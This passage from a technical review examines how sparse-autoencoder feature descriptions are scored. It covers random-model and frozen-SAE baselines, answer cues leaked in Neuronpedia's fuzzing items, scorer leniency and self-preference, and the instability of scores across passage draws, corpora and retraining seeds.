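Real layers are not purely linear, so Heap and colleagues tried the idea on small random networks with a nonlinearity. SAEs could encode the networks' output fairly sparsely even when the input was Gaussian noise. Random networks may preserve sparse structure in their input and also create some of their own, but the paper does not establish which effect matters more in a transformer.

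The null test can give a different result on data other than language. Heap and colleagues cite a study of chess models in which SAEs found much more meaningful structure in the trained network than in a random one. They suggest that rarity and meaning go together in language, where a word like "serendipitous" is both rare and meaningful, but not necessarily in a board game.

The paper acknowledges that its experiments covered only one family of models, one body of text and one explainer. It claims that average scores are poor evidence that SAEs learn more from a trained model than from a random one, not that SAEs learn nothing more.

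### Freezing part of the SAE

Korznikov and colleagues constrained either the decoder, which holds the features' directions, or the encoder, which determines when they activate. They did this in three ways:

- In the **frozen decoder** version, the directions stay at their random starting values and only the encoder learns.
- In the **soft-frozen decoder** version, the directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value.
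- In the **frozen encoder** version, the encoder's directions stay random. Training can adjust the activation threshold and the decoder, but not which direction in the model's activity a feature responds to.

The main experiments used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and dictionaries of 73,728 features. To score descriptions, the researchers took 200 random features from each SAE with about 160 active features per token, excluding dead features, which made up at most about 1% of any dictionary. GPT-4o mini described each feature from up to 15 of the passages that activated it most strongly. A second instance then judged 100 test passages, 50 that activated the feature at varying strengths and 50 random ones that did not. The score is the proportion it got right, so chance is 0.5.

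With a design called BatchTopK, which keeps the strongest activations across a batch of tokens, the fully trained SAE averaged 0.90 and the soft-frozen version 0.88. The paper gives a share only for the frozen encoder, where about 30% of features scored above 0.7. It doesn't state the corresponding share for full training, but the average sets a minimum. If a proportion $p$ of features score above 0.7, those can score at most 1 and the rest at most 0.7, so

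$$0.90 \leq p + 0.7\,(1-p)$$

and $p$ must be at least two thirds. The same reasoning gives at least 60% for the soft-frozen version, and an average of at most about 0.79 for the frozen encoder.

| SAE | Explained variance | Average score | Share above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.90 | At least 67% (derived) |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.88 | At least 60% (derived) |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | At most 0.79 (derived) | About 30% |

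The margin of error on 30% of 200 features is about 6 points, so the frozen encoder falls well short of full training. The soft-frozen version comes close, and the difference of 0.02 comes from a single run. Assuming individual scores have a standard deviation of about 0.1, a difference between two samples of 200 has a standard error of 0.01, so 0.02 is on the edge of what chance would produce.

### How random the soft-frozen version is

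Korznikov and colleagues argue that the soft-frozen SAE has practically no chance of finding a given true feature. They calculate a probability below $10^{-315}$ that a random direction in Gemma's activations has a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with any of the 73,728 starting directions. They chose the 0.8 limit after noticing that most directions in an ordinary SAE had barely moved by 5% of the way through training, when reconstruction was already close to its final quality.

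The calculation is about a close match, though, and the constraint leaves considerable room for a partial one. If $r$ is a feature's starting direction and $u$ is any direction at right angles to it, the SAE may learn

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u$$

which has a cosine of 0.6 with $u$. In a space of 2,304 dimensions nearly every direction is almost at right angles to $r$, so each feature can turn a good part of the way towards whatever direction is useful. A tighter limit of 0.95 would cut that cosine to 0.31. The researchers did try this limit, and performance on two other tests fell only slightly, but they don't report description scores for it.

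The encoder in this version learns freely, which matters more for the interpretable share. Detection tests only when a feature activates, not the decoder's directions. The score of 0.88 therefore shows that good descriptions are weak evidence that the directions are right. It doesn't show that random activation patterns are as easy to describe as learned ones. The frozen encoder tests that, and its features did much worse.

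The constrained versions were also competitive on the other tests, though they did not always equal full training. One test measures how well a single feature can identify a concept, such as the sentiment of a review. Full training scored 0.72, the frozen decoder 0.69, the soft-frozen decoder 0.66 and the frozen encoder 0.64, where guessing gives 0.50. Another test measures how well one fact about a city can be changed while others are left alone, and the soft-frozen version scored 0.73 against 0.72 for full training. Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama 3 8B, full training was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on the first test and 20 of 30 on the second. The abstract's claim that the baselines "match" full training is therefore somewhat too strong, although many of the gaps are small.

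Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as "a critique of current evaluation methodology, not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". They suggest routinely comparing new SAE designs with the three frozen versions. A design that clearly beat the frozen versions would have better evidence in its favour.

### What a baseline share means

A scorer that guesses on 100 passages has less than a one in 10,000 chance of getting more than 70 right. Most of the 30% of frozen-encoder features that passed must therefore have had a pattern that the description helped to predict, or at least some regularity in the test passages that the scorer could use. This means the 30% should not be read as a false-positive rate, the share of features that pass when there is nothing to find. Measuring how often a description passes without being informative requires a different comparison, such as shuffled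 descriptions or a rule that ignores the description.

The tokens that activate a random direction can share a real pattern because Gemma's activations are organised. With 160 of 73,728 features active at a time, the average feature activates on about one token in 460. These are the tokens whose activations point furthest in the feature's direction, and if Gemma gives similar activations to words with similar meanings, they may well have something in common. Korznikov and colleagues show features from their constrained SAEs with descriptions like "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals". Such a description can be correct, and can even reflect something Gemma learned, without the feature being one of the parts Gemma computes with.

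A feature with a good description may support any of three claims: that people can predict when it activates, that its activation pattern comes from what the model learned, and that SAE training found a unit the model uses. A high score is direct evidence for the first claim. The high scores of random models weaken the evidence for the second, and those of frozen SAEs weaken the evidence for the third.

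The strength of that inference depends on the ratio of the two shares. Suppose someone mixes features from the fully trained and frozen-encoder SAEs and draws one at random. Learning that it scored above 0.7 changes the odds that it came from the trained SAE as follows:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{\text{share of trained features that pass}}{\text{baseline share}}$$

The trained share is between 67% and 100% and the baseline share is about 30%, so a pass raises the odds that a feature came from the trained SAE by a factor of 2.2 to 3.3, which is weak evidence. With the soft-frozen version as the baseline, the factor is probably close to 1, and a pass would be almost no evidence of which SAE the feature came from. A baseline share is therefore hard to interpret unless the researcher also states what was random.

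Subtracting the baseline share doesn't give the share of features that reflect learning, either. Suppose 70% of features pass in a trained model and 60% in a random one. More than 10% of the trained model's features could still be the product of training, because the trained model might have none of the random model's single-token features and a completely different set of passing features in their place. The entropy results suggest that this happens to some extent, since the trained model has complex features with good scores that the random ones lack. A single-token feature in a trained model also isn't necessarily an artefact, because a language model has to represent which word it is reading.

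### Metrics that detect training

Some measures do separate trained SAEs from untrained ones. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, compared several measures on SAEs for image models. They used two collections of photographs. In one, people had labelled birds with attributes such as a striped belly, and in the other, they had labelled the objects in everyday scenes. The researchers computed each measure for trained SAEs, for an SAE with random weights and for random activations.

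Three existing measures failed in different ways. The first, which measures how much the images that activate a feature resemble each other, hardly changed between the three conditions. The second, which measures how well features predict labelled attributes, separated the conditions on the everyday scenes but not on the birds. The untrained SAE scored higher than the trained ones on the third, which measures whether images that were neighbours in the original model are still neighbours in the SAE's code. The first two were not designed to rate a whole SAE, and the researchers averaged them over all features.

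Their own two measures passed. The first, MATCHScore, takes each labelled attribute, finds up to three features that together activate on the right images, and calculates an F1 score for the match. The second, TAPAScore, uses pairs of images that differ in one respect. An image generator might change a bird's belly from plain to striped, for example, and leave everything else as it was. If $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ is the average change in whether the features matched to the new attribute are active, and $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$ is the same for the attribute that disappeared, then

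$$\text{TAPAScore} = \Delta_{\text{add}} - \Delta_{\text{rem}}$$

Features score high when they switch on and off with their attributes. Both measures fell clearly for the untrained SAE and for random activations, TAPAScore to nearly zero.

Even on MATCHScore, an untrained SAE scores above zero, and it scores higher with a larger dictionary because more features could match an attribute by chance. Klotz and colleagues therefore subtract the untrained SAE's score when they compare dictionaries of different sizes. This use of subtraction is reasonable because it corrects for the number of candidates and isn't used to decide which individual features are real. After the correction, larger dictionaries often still matched the labels better, but in several designs their features responded less reliably to the edited images.

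The study did not test detection or fuzzing, so it doesn't show how an interpretable share would have performed on these SAEs. Its measures also require labels, so an SAE gets no credit for a feature that responds to something nobody annotated, and most text has no annotations of this kind.

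## Neuronpedia's stored scores and rules that ignore the explanation

Random models and frozen SAEs provide one kind of baseline. Another keeps the model and the SAE unchanged but removes the description. If a simple rule can answer the scorer's test items without using the description, a high score on those items is poor evidence that the description is right. In an October 2026 preprint, Chen found such rules for several public sets of test items, including one from Neuronpedia, a website that lists SAE features with their descriptions and scores.

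### How the fuzzing items reveal their answers

Chen drew 500 random features from an SAE on layer 8 of GPT-2 small and collected 1,001 fuzzing runs that Neuronpedia had stored for them. Gemini 2.0 Flash was the scorer in 500 runs, Llama 3.1 70B in another 500 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in one. Each run had 20 positives and 5 negatives. (Neuronpedia's page on this score describes a larger test with 100 of each.)

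Each passage was 17 tokens long. Neuronpedia cut the positive passages around the feature's strongest activation, so 91.3% of them had their peak on the ninth token, the centre. The software then marked every token with at least 30% of the passage's maximum activation. The peak always meets this threshold, so nearly every positive passage had a mark at its centre.

A negative has no activations to mark, so the software marked tokens at random positions. The number of marks was the average number of active tokens in the positives, rounded up. But the software reset its random number generator to the same seed for each negative, so the marks fell on the same positions in every negative of a run, and almost never on the centre. Negatives also had more marks than positives, 3.6 against 1.9 on average, because the software's average included active tokens that were too weak to be marked in the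 positives.

In a positive passage for the invented "degrees" feature, the ninth token would be "degrees", and it would be marked. A negative passage about a harbour might have marks on its third, sixth, twelfth and fifteenth tokens. Anyone who accepts passages with a marked ninth token and rejects the rest would get both right without knowing that the feature concerns temperature.

Over the 1,001 runs, this rule had a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models. With 20 positives and 5 negatives, a mistake on a positive lowers balanced accuracy by 0.025 and a mistake on a negative lowers it by 0.1, so the rule made fewer than one mistake per run on average. A second rule, which rejects only passages with the same number of marks as the negatives, scored 0.969.

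The 0.979 depends on Chen's inference about which version of the software had run. Neuronpedia stored the passages, activations and verdicts but not the marks, so Chen rebuilt the marks from that version's code. If the inference is wrong, only the positions of the marks in the negatives would change. If those positions were random, 3.6 marks among 17 tokens would hit the centre about 21% of the time, which caps the centre rule at about 0.89. Chen calculates 0.880 for this case, which is still above the scorers' average, but the rule would beat the scorer in only 523 of the 1,001 runs, which is consistent with chance. The counting rule is more reliable evidence because it doesn't depend on the positions.

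Other versions of the test have other cues. Neuronpedia's newer runs on Gemma 2 2B use 127-token windows where the peak can be anywhere, and the centre rule scores only 0.552. The counting rule scores 0.981 and the scorers 0.794, though on just 27 runs covering 12 features. In items that Chen built with the current version of EleutherAI's scoring library, every negative has a mark at one fixed position, but only 4.3% of positives do. A rule that rejects every item with a mark there scores 0.978.

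### The most that marks can give away

How well a rule can do from the marks alone depends on how differently positives and negatives are marked. Let $P_+(m)$ be the proportion of positives with mark pattern $m$, and $P_-(m)$ the proportion of negatives. The total variation distance between them is

$$\text{TV} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_m \lvert P_+(m) - P_-(m)\rvert$$

which is 0 if the two groups have identical patterns in identical proportions and 1 if they share no pattern. Any rule that reads only the marks then satisfies

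$$\text{BA} \leq \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + \text{TV})$$

The best such rule accepts exactly the patterns that are more common among positives than among negatives. For example, if every negative has four marks and only 5% of positives do, the TV between their mark counts is 0.95, and a rule that counts marks can score 0.975.

Giving each negative the marks of a randomly chosen positive for the same feature would make TV zero, so by the bound, no rule based on marks alone could be expected to beat 0.5. Chen derived this remedy but did not build or test it.

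Even if the marks were matched, the text itself would still contain clues. Chen trained a small model to predict which tokens activate a feature, given the description and one of Neuronpedia's passages. On new features, its predictions had a correlation of 0.526 with the truth. The same model trained without descriptions reached 0.438, or 83% as much. The central peak probably accounts for part of this, because the correlation for the version with descriptions fell to 0.193 on passages cut at random offsets.

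The passages in detection are unmarked, but always giving the same answer can still score well if the score is the fraction of correct answers. In the SAEBench test that Karvonen and colleagues describe, ten of the 14 passages are random, so always answering "no" would score about 71% if the feature is inactive in all ten.

### Knowing which excerpts are strong

In OpenAI's simulation scores for GPT-2 XL neurons, the cue is instead the order of the excerpts, because the files list each neuron's five top-activating excerpts before the random ones. On 400 neurons, Chen tried a rule that predicts 1 for every token of the first five excerpts and 0 for every other token. Its average correlation with the real activations was 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations, and it beat GPT-4 on 287 of the neurons.

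The rule doesn't locate a single active token. To see how it can still score this well, suppose activations are on or off and all of them fall in the first half of the text. If a proportion $p$ of all tokens are active, the rule's correlation is

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}$$

The correlation is 0.22 when each strong excerpt has six active tokens ($p$ is 30/640) and 0.09 when each has one, so the cue is most useful for neurons that activate on many tokens.

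GPT-4 did not see the order of the excerpts, so it could not have used it, and Chen devised the rule after looking at the data. But a simulator can get the same benefit by inferring from the description which excerpts are on topic. Predicting each excerpt's true average activation for all its tokens would give a correlation of 0.288, so a lower correlation does not show that the simulator can tell which tokens within an excerpt activate the neuron.

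Chen separates the two abilities by splitting the correlation:

$$r = r_{\text{within}}\sqrt{(1-v)(1-\hat{v})} + r_{\text{between}}\sqrt{v\hat{v}}$$

Here $r_{\text{within}}$ is the correlation within excerpts and $r_{\text{between}}$ is the correlation between excerpt averages. The proportion of variance that lies between excerpts is $v$ for the real activations and $\hat{v}$ for the predicted ones. The split matters when comparing scorers. Jev, a commercial model that assigns probabilities to a fixed list of answers, beat GPT-4 on these neurons by 0.037, but about 0.027 of that came from telling excerpts apart and 0.010 from placing activations within them.

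### Whether the scorers followed the cues

If a rule that ignores the explanation scores well, this shows that the scorers could have found the answer the same way, but not that they did. A scorer that only followed the centre marks would have scored about 0.98, while the actual average was 0.838.

Chen also looked for items where following the centre mark gives the wrong answer, and found only 16 per scorer among the stored runs for the SAE's first 50 features. Three language models each accepted nine or ten of the 11 positives with no mark at the centre, and rejected all five negatives that had one. A scorer that follows the centre mark would not behave this way, but 16 items are too few to rule out occasional use. The counting cue is harder to dismiss, because the scorers did somewhat better on features where the counting rule also did better, with a rank correlation of about 0.3. They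 may have been responding to the number of marks, or features with one sharp peak may be easier for both the scorers and the rule.

In the fuzzing test by Paulo and colleagues, random descriptions did about as well as guessing, which is another reason to doubt that scorers rely on such cues. If the scorer could have found the answers from the marks alone, random descriptions would have done well too. However, the test did not use Neuronpedia's items.

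### Reporting the best rule and a shuffled control

Chen recommends reporting the scorer's score alongside the score that the best rule that ignores the explanation gets on the same items, with the set of candidate rules fixed in advance. The scorer's score counts as evidence for the description only if it is higher than the rule's and falls to the rule's level or below when the scorer receives another feature's description (a shuffled description).

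Few of Neuronpedia's stored runs would meet even the first condition. Using the rebuilt marks, Gemini beat the centre rule in 59 of its 500 runs (12%) and Llama in 23 of 500 (5%). The rule scores 0.979, which leaves so little room above it that even an excellent description would usually fail, so these figures are not estimates of the interpretable share. They are much stronger evidence of a problem with the test items than with the descriptions.

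A better test uses items on which the rules fail. For 49 of the features, Chen cut 64-token windows from web text with the peak activation at a random position, and added windows chosen at random. Predicting an activation at the centre of every window gave a correlation of 0.003. Both models were clearly using the descriptions, because shuffling them lowered Jev's score from 0.331 to 0.013 and Llama 3.1 8B's from 0.194 to 0.019.

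Anyone who builds such windows has to run the model with the special token that normally starts a text. When Chen left out this token on Neuronpedia's passages, the recomputed activations had a median correlation of 0.08 with the stored ones.

A shuffled control helps even if nobody has thought of the right rule, because it changes only the description. It may still miss a scorer's reliance on the marks. Given an obviously wrong description, a scorer could reject every passage and get 0.5, even if it would have used the marks with a plausible description. The control therefore complements the explanation-free rules but doesn't replace them.

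### The same ranking and a different share

If cues raised every score equally, the best-described features would still rank highest, which is enough for many purposes. Chen tested whether the cue changes the ranking by comparing Jev's simulation scores on Neuronpedia's passages with those on the windows cut at random. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.73. The scores on Neuronpedia's passages had a lower rank correlation, 0.51, with the scores of a rule that predicts activity only at the centre. By the criterion Chen had set beforehand, these results did not show that the cue reorders features.

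The test was not very sensitive. On artificial rankings, it detected reordering every time only when the cue's weight in the mixture was at least 0.7. It covered only one scorer and 49 features from a single SAE. Chen is the sole author, and the code is due to be released only on publication. Neuronpedia's stored runs are public, though, so others can try the rules on them.

Jev averaged 0.478 on Neuronpedia's passages and 0.331 on the new windows, with lower scores for 44 of the 49 features. The new windows also differ from the passages in length and in their mix of positives and negatives, so the cue may not account for the whole drop.

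An interpretable share depends on this level. If every score rises by $\delta$, the share at threshold $\tau$ becomes

$$\hat{p}_{\text{new}}(\tau) = \hat{p}_{\text{old}}(\tau - \delta)$$

so raising all the scores by 0.05 has the same effect as lowering the threshold by 0.05. The ranking stays exactly as it was.

Changing the scorer can produce a shift of this size. On the same 500 GPT-2 features, Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 0.864 and Llama 3.1 70B averaged 0.812. Chen does not give shares, but if each scorer's results followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1, they would be roughly as follows:

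| Threshold | Share with Gemini | Share with Llama |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 95% | 87% |
| 0.8 | 74% | 55% |
| 0.9 | 36% | 19% |

We can't tell from the two averages which scorer is more accurate. Finding out requires people to judge individual features, as in the later expert diagnosis of a Gemma 2 9B dictionary.

Two capable scorers do not always differ this much. In Paulo and colleagues' study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B each gave the same descriptions a median fuzzing score of 0.76.

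### Lenient scorers

Language models differ in how readily they answer yes, even when they are about equally accurate. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten models judge 600 answers to difficult questions, with the correct answers supplied. Average accuracy was 96.5%. They defined leniency as the share of a judge's errors that were wrong acceptances. Leniency changed by up to 56.1 percentage points when they switched models, but a typical judge made only about 21 errors, so this amounts to about a dozen verdicts. Leniency could matter more in feature scoring, where errors are much more common.

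The worked examples in a prompt can also make a judge lenient. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026), a judge grading answers to questions about videos accepted 86% of them on one dataset and 83% on another when most of its examples were acceptances. These rates were 29.5 and 19.5 points above the human consensus. An equal skew towards rejection had almost no effect. The sample fuzzing prompt that Paulo and colleagues print is fairly balanced, with three correct markings and two wrong ones.

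Balanced accuracy gives some protection against a lenient scorer, because one that accepts 10% more of the positives and 10% more of the negatives gets the same score as before. A single verdict per feature gives no such protection, since each extra acceptance adds directly to the interpretable share. Balanced accuracy also doesn't help with a scorer that cannot recognise wrong answers at all. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) describes an "agreeableness bias" in which judges accept most correct outputs but also too many incorrect ones. When EleutherAI introduced fuzzing in 2024, its researchers reported a similar problem. They wrote that their scorer "utterly fails" on wrongly marked passages, even though the wrong marks were random.

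### When one model explains and scores

Researchers often use the same model to write explanations and to score them. Karvonen and colleagues used GPT-4o mini, Paulo and colleagues used Llama 3.1 70B, and van der Ben and colleagues used Gemini Flash as their main explainer and only scorer. The model may then favour its own text, a bias called self-preference.

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) found that models rated their own outputs above other texts that people considered equally good. The preference was stronger in models that were better at recognising their own writing. Later work questions the size of this effect. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a strong model may prefer its own answers to a much weaker model's simply because they are better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) objects that many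 studies drew judges and competitors from the same pool of models, so each judge faced a different set of competitors.

These studies concern judges that rate the quality of a text. In detection, fuzzing and simulation, the scorer predicts activations that are then checked against the SAE's actual activations, so a bias toward a description doesn't make the predictions more accurate. A model might still predict more accurately from its own phrasing, which would raise the score without making the description more useful to people.

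Paulo and colleagues' results offer a rough check, because they scored descriptions from several sources, apparently all with Llama 3.1 70B. The median scores were:

| Source of descriptions | Fuzzing | Detection | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.29 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Human | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.36 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.26 |

Llama did no better with its own descriptions than with Claude's or the human ones, and in simulation it did noticeably better with the human ones. This is mild evidence against a large advantage for its own phrasing. It doesn't rule out a small one, since Llama's descriptions might have been slightly worse, and the human descriptions covered only 100 features. Scoring the same descriptions with a second model from another developer would be a more direct check. By Paulo and colleagues' estimates,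 fuzzing 500 features with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 100 passages each, would have cost about $31.

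## Repeated scoring of the same features under different settings

A feature's score can vary between runs even with the same SAE, scorer and scoring method, because each run tests the feature on only a few passages. In July 2026, van der Ben and colleagues at ETH Zürich measured the size of this variation by scoring the same features repeatedly and changing one setting at a time.

### What moved the scores

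The study used Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, an open multilingual model from Switzerland. The main SAEs had 16,384 and 65,536 features. Each feature received scores for simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity, which measures whether its strong activations fall only on passages that fit the description. The researchers varied four settings:

- **Corpus:** the Pile (the mixed text on which both SAEs were trained), C4 (web text), Wikipedia, or computer code from GitHub.
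- **Draw:** five random selections of ten passages from the 100 that activate the feature most strongly, each with a new description and score.
- **Explainer:** Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini, given the same passages.
- **Wording:** the original description or one of three paraphrases.

They summarised the results with the intraclass correlation (ICC), the part of the variance in scores that comes from lasting differences between features:

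$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variance between features and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance of one feature's score across runs. The ICC is 1 if every feature gets its own fixed score each time, and about 0 if the features differ only by chance. It is also roughly the correlation to expect between the scores from two runs. The study treats values below 0.5 as poor and values of 0.75 or more as good. For detection, the most stable of the four metrics overall, the ICCs were as follows, with 95% confidence intervals:

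| Setting changed | Pythia-160M | Apertus-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Draw | 0.178 (0.126 to 0.232) | 0.071 (0.014 to 0.132) |
| Corpus | 0.151 (0.087 to 0.207) | 0.414 (0.267 to 0.531) |
| Explainer | 0.747 (0.591 to 0.854) | 0.846 (0.796 to 0.886) |
| Wording | 0.824 (0.699 to 0.895) | 0.926 (0.888 to 0.952) |

Detection scores were consistent only when the passages stayed the same, as they do when the explainer or wording changes. Drawing new passages or switching to another corpus replaces them.

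In all five draws, the explainer described one Pythia feature as responding to algebraic equations, in nearly identical words, but the feature's simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73, while its detection score was 0.65 every time. Checking that repeated descriptions agree is therefore not enough to show that the scores are reliable.

The low ICC across draws is partly due to the short test. With ten positive and ten negative passages, one changed answer moves a detection score by 0.05. Within a draw, the scores of different Pythia features had a standard deviation of only 0.05 to 0.06, so one changed answer could move a feature past many others in the ranking. The test by Paulo and colleagues has 200 passages, so one changed answer moves the score by 0.005. That test should be more reliable, but the ETH study doesn't show by how much.

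The results for fuzzing and simulation are harder to generalise. Van der Ben and colleagues call fuzzing unreliable under every change, and even paraphrasing gave it an ICC below 0.3. But their average fuzzing scores were only about 0.51 to 0.57, close to chance, whereas Paulo and colleagues reported a median of 0.76. If nearly every feature scores close to chance, the ICC will be low because there are few lasting differences between features. The low reliability may therefore come from this version of the test rather than from fuzzing in general.

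For simulation, the ICC across draws was slightly negative on both models, which the study interprets to mean that the rankings were less consistent than chance. But the form of ICC used for draws also counts a shift in every feature's score between draws as noise, and the average simulation score on Pythia ranged from −0.12 in one draw to 0.52 in another. In addition, the simulation prompt printed in the paper calls for one number per passage, although the paper describes the metric as token by token. If the scores came from that prompt, each correlation used very few predictions, and ordinary simulation may be more stable.

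### Stable averages and changing ranks

The average detection score hardly changed between draws, staying between 0.61 and 0.63 on Pythia and at about 0.60 on Apertus. But the ranking of individual features changed. The published overlap figures imply that, on average, fewer than one of the ten best Pythia features in one draw was among the ten best in another. Picking ten at random each time would give an overlap of about 0.4 features. On Apertus, the overlap was no better than chance.

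About nine of the ten best features on Pythia stayed in the top ten after paraphrasing, but only about one did after changing the explainer, despite the ICC of 0.747. Ties may explain the low overlap. Detection scores come in steps of 0.05 and many features share the same score, so which features make the top ten is partly arbitrary.

This instability matters most to people who use scores to pick individual features, for example to steer a model. It also matters to people who only want the interpretable share, because errors in individual scores cancel out in an average but usually not in a share.

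### How noise changes a share

Suppose that scores follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and that a proportion $R$ of their variance reflects lasting differences between features. ($R$ is the reliability, for which the ICC is an estimate.) The share at threshold $\tau$, with noise and without it, is

$$p_{\text{observed}} = 1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{\tau-\mu}{\sigma}\right), \qquad p_{\text{noise-free}} = 1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{\tau-\mu}{\sigma\sqrt{R}}\right)$$

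where $\Phi(z)$ is the proportion of a standard normal distribution that lies below $z$. Assume a mean of 0.67, an observed standard deviation of 0.15 and the reliability of 0.178 from the Pythia draws. Without noise, the standard deviation would be only 0.063, and the shares would be:

| Threshold | Observed share | Share without noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 68% | 87% |
| 0.67 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.70 | 42% | 32% |
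| 0.80 | 19% | 2% |

Noise moves features across the threshold in both directions, but more cross from the side where most features are. When the threshold is above the mean, most features are below it, so more rise above it than fall below it and the interpretable share goes up. The share goes down when the threshold is below the mean. The upward and downward crossings cancel only when the threshold equals the mean.

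Scoring everything again would not reveal the problem. Each new draw would give about 19% at a threshold of 0.8, but with mostly different features. Under the same assumptions, a feature that passes once has a 27% chance of passing in the next draw, compared with 19% for a feature picked at random. The best estimate of a feature's noise-free score also lies much closer to the mean than its observed score does:

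$$\text{estimate} = \mu + R\,(s - \mu)$$

A feature that scores 0.85 therefore has an expected noise-free score of only 0.70.

Averaging each feature's score over several draws before applying the threshold reduces the error. The reliability of an average over $k$ draws is

$$R_k = \frac{kR}{1+(k-1)R}$$

With five draws, the reliability rises from 0.178 to 0.52, and the share at 0.8 falls from 19% to about 7%. Reaching a reliability of 0.75 would take 14 draws on Pythia and 40 on Apertus.

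The standard deviation of 0.15 is an assumption. Van der Ben and colleagues found values of about 0.14 to 0.16 in some of their experiments on Apertus, but the Pythia draws with the reliability of 0.178 had a standard deviation of 0.05 to 0.06 and a mean of about 0.62. With that mean and standard deviation, almost no feature would reach 0.8, with or without noise. The example shows the direction of the error, but its size depends on the mean, spread and reliability of the test.

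### Which features get a score at all

The corpus also determines how many features can be scored, which is the denominator of the pass rate. Of 300 randomly chosen Pythia features, 258 activated strongly enough to be scored on at least one passage from the Pile, but only 215 did on Wikipedia. If 60% of the scored features passed on each corpus, the share of all 300 that passed would be 52% on the Pile and 43% on Wikipedia.

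Requiring a minimum number of activating passages removes many more features. On Apertus, 264 of the 2,000 sampled features had at least one activating passage in any of the four corpora, but only 130 had at least ten, a loss of 51%. An interpretable share calculated from those 130 would describe only 6.5% of the sampled features, and these would tend to be the ones that activate most often. Each corpus contained only 320,000 tokens, about a thirtieth of the text that Paulo and colleagues used, so a larger sample of text would recover some of the missing features.

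Some of the variation between corpora is probably real. A feature for programming syntax should score differently on Wikipedia than on code. One Pythia feature got a description about bacterial species on the Pile and one about computer viruses on GitHub, with simulation scores of 0.87 and 0.79. Both descriptions seem to capture part of a broader idea of infection. But the researchers report that scores were also inconsistent between the Pile and C4, which are both general web text, and specialised features can't easily explain that.

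### Settings compared with SAE designs

Van der Ben and colleagues also compared three SAE designs: BatchTopK, a standard ReLU design, and Matryoshka, which trains smaller dictionaries nested inside a larger one. They then divided the variance in scores between the design and the four settings. For detection, the percentages in their appendix are:

| Source of variance | Pythia-160M | Apertus-8B |
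|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 60% | 46% |
| Draw | 20% | 17% |
| Explainer | 11% | 9% |
| Wording | 8% | 13% |
| SAE design | 1% | 15% |

Together, the four settings accounted for more than the design did on every metric and for both models. But this compares the sum of four sources with a single source, and on Apertus the design accounted for more than either the explainer or the wording. The figures are approximate. The paper's main text gives 50% for the corpus and 11% for the design on Apertus.

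The averages show more directly why comparing designs is risky. On Apertus, the BatchTopK SAE had the highest average detection score, at 0.70 against 0.62 for the other two, but the lowest average simulation score, at 0.51 against 0.64 and 0.68. The same BatchTopK SAE, with the same explainer and corpus, averaged 0.70 on detection in the wording experiment but 0.62 in the explainer experiment. A gap of 0.08 between SAEs from two papers could therefore come entirely from differences in test setup.

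The study used one scorer, Gemini Flash, throughout, so it doesn't show how much scores change with the scorer. *C²R* offers a little evidence on this. It replaced GPT-5-mini with GPT-5 as the judge, and the two sets of scores had a correlation above 0.81 for every method. In a test with three human annotators and 30 features, human and model scores had a correlation of 0.74. These correlations are reassuring for rankings, but GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini come from the same developer.

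Gemini Flash also wrote the paraphrases, so it might have favoured its own phrasing. A check with paraphrases by GPT-4o mini gave a similar ICC for detection, 0.868 against 0.824. The other main limits are that the study covers one layer of each model and 100 to 267 features per condition, and that it tests only the consistency of scores. A perfectly consistent score could still be a poor measure of interpretability. The researchers don't claim that their findings extend to other scorers, layers or SAE designs.

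### Retraining from another random seed

All the tests above keep the trained SAE fixed. But training starts from random weights, so a different seed can produce a different dictionary from the same data. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) matched the features of SAEs that differed only in their seed. It counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched those of a single feature in the other SAE, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

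Two SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, each with 32,768 features, shared only 42% of them. For SAEs with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, the overlap was 30%. Even with nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one of them had no match in the other eight.

Paulo and Belrose then described the features of two Pythia SAEs and scored them by detection on 200 passages each. The average score was 0.72, with quartiles of 0.62 and 0.80. If the scores were normally distributed, those quartiles would correspond to a standard deviation of about 0.13, close to the 0.15 assumed above. Features found in more of the SAEs scored higher on average, but many features found in only one also scored well. One of these activated on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases and scored 0.865, although its closest match in the other SAE had a similarity of 0.10.

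Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, extended this to 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. They called a feature stable if at least 95% of the other SAEs had a similar feature, and unstable if at most 5% did. About half of the features were stable and a tenth were unstable. Perfect detection scores were 4.5 times as common among stable features as among unstable ones. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the descriptions of unstable features, compared with 11% for stable ones.

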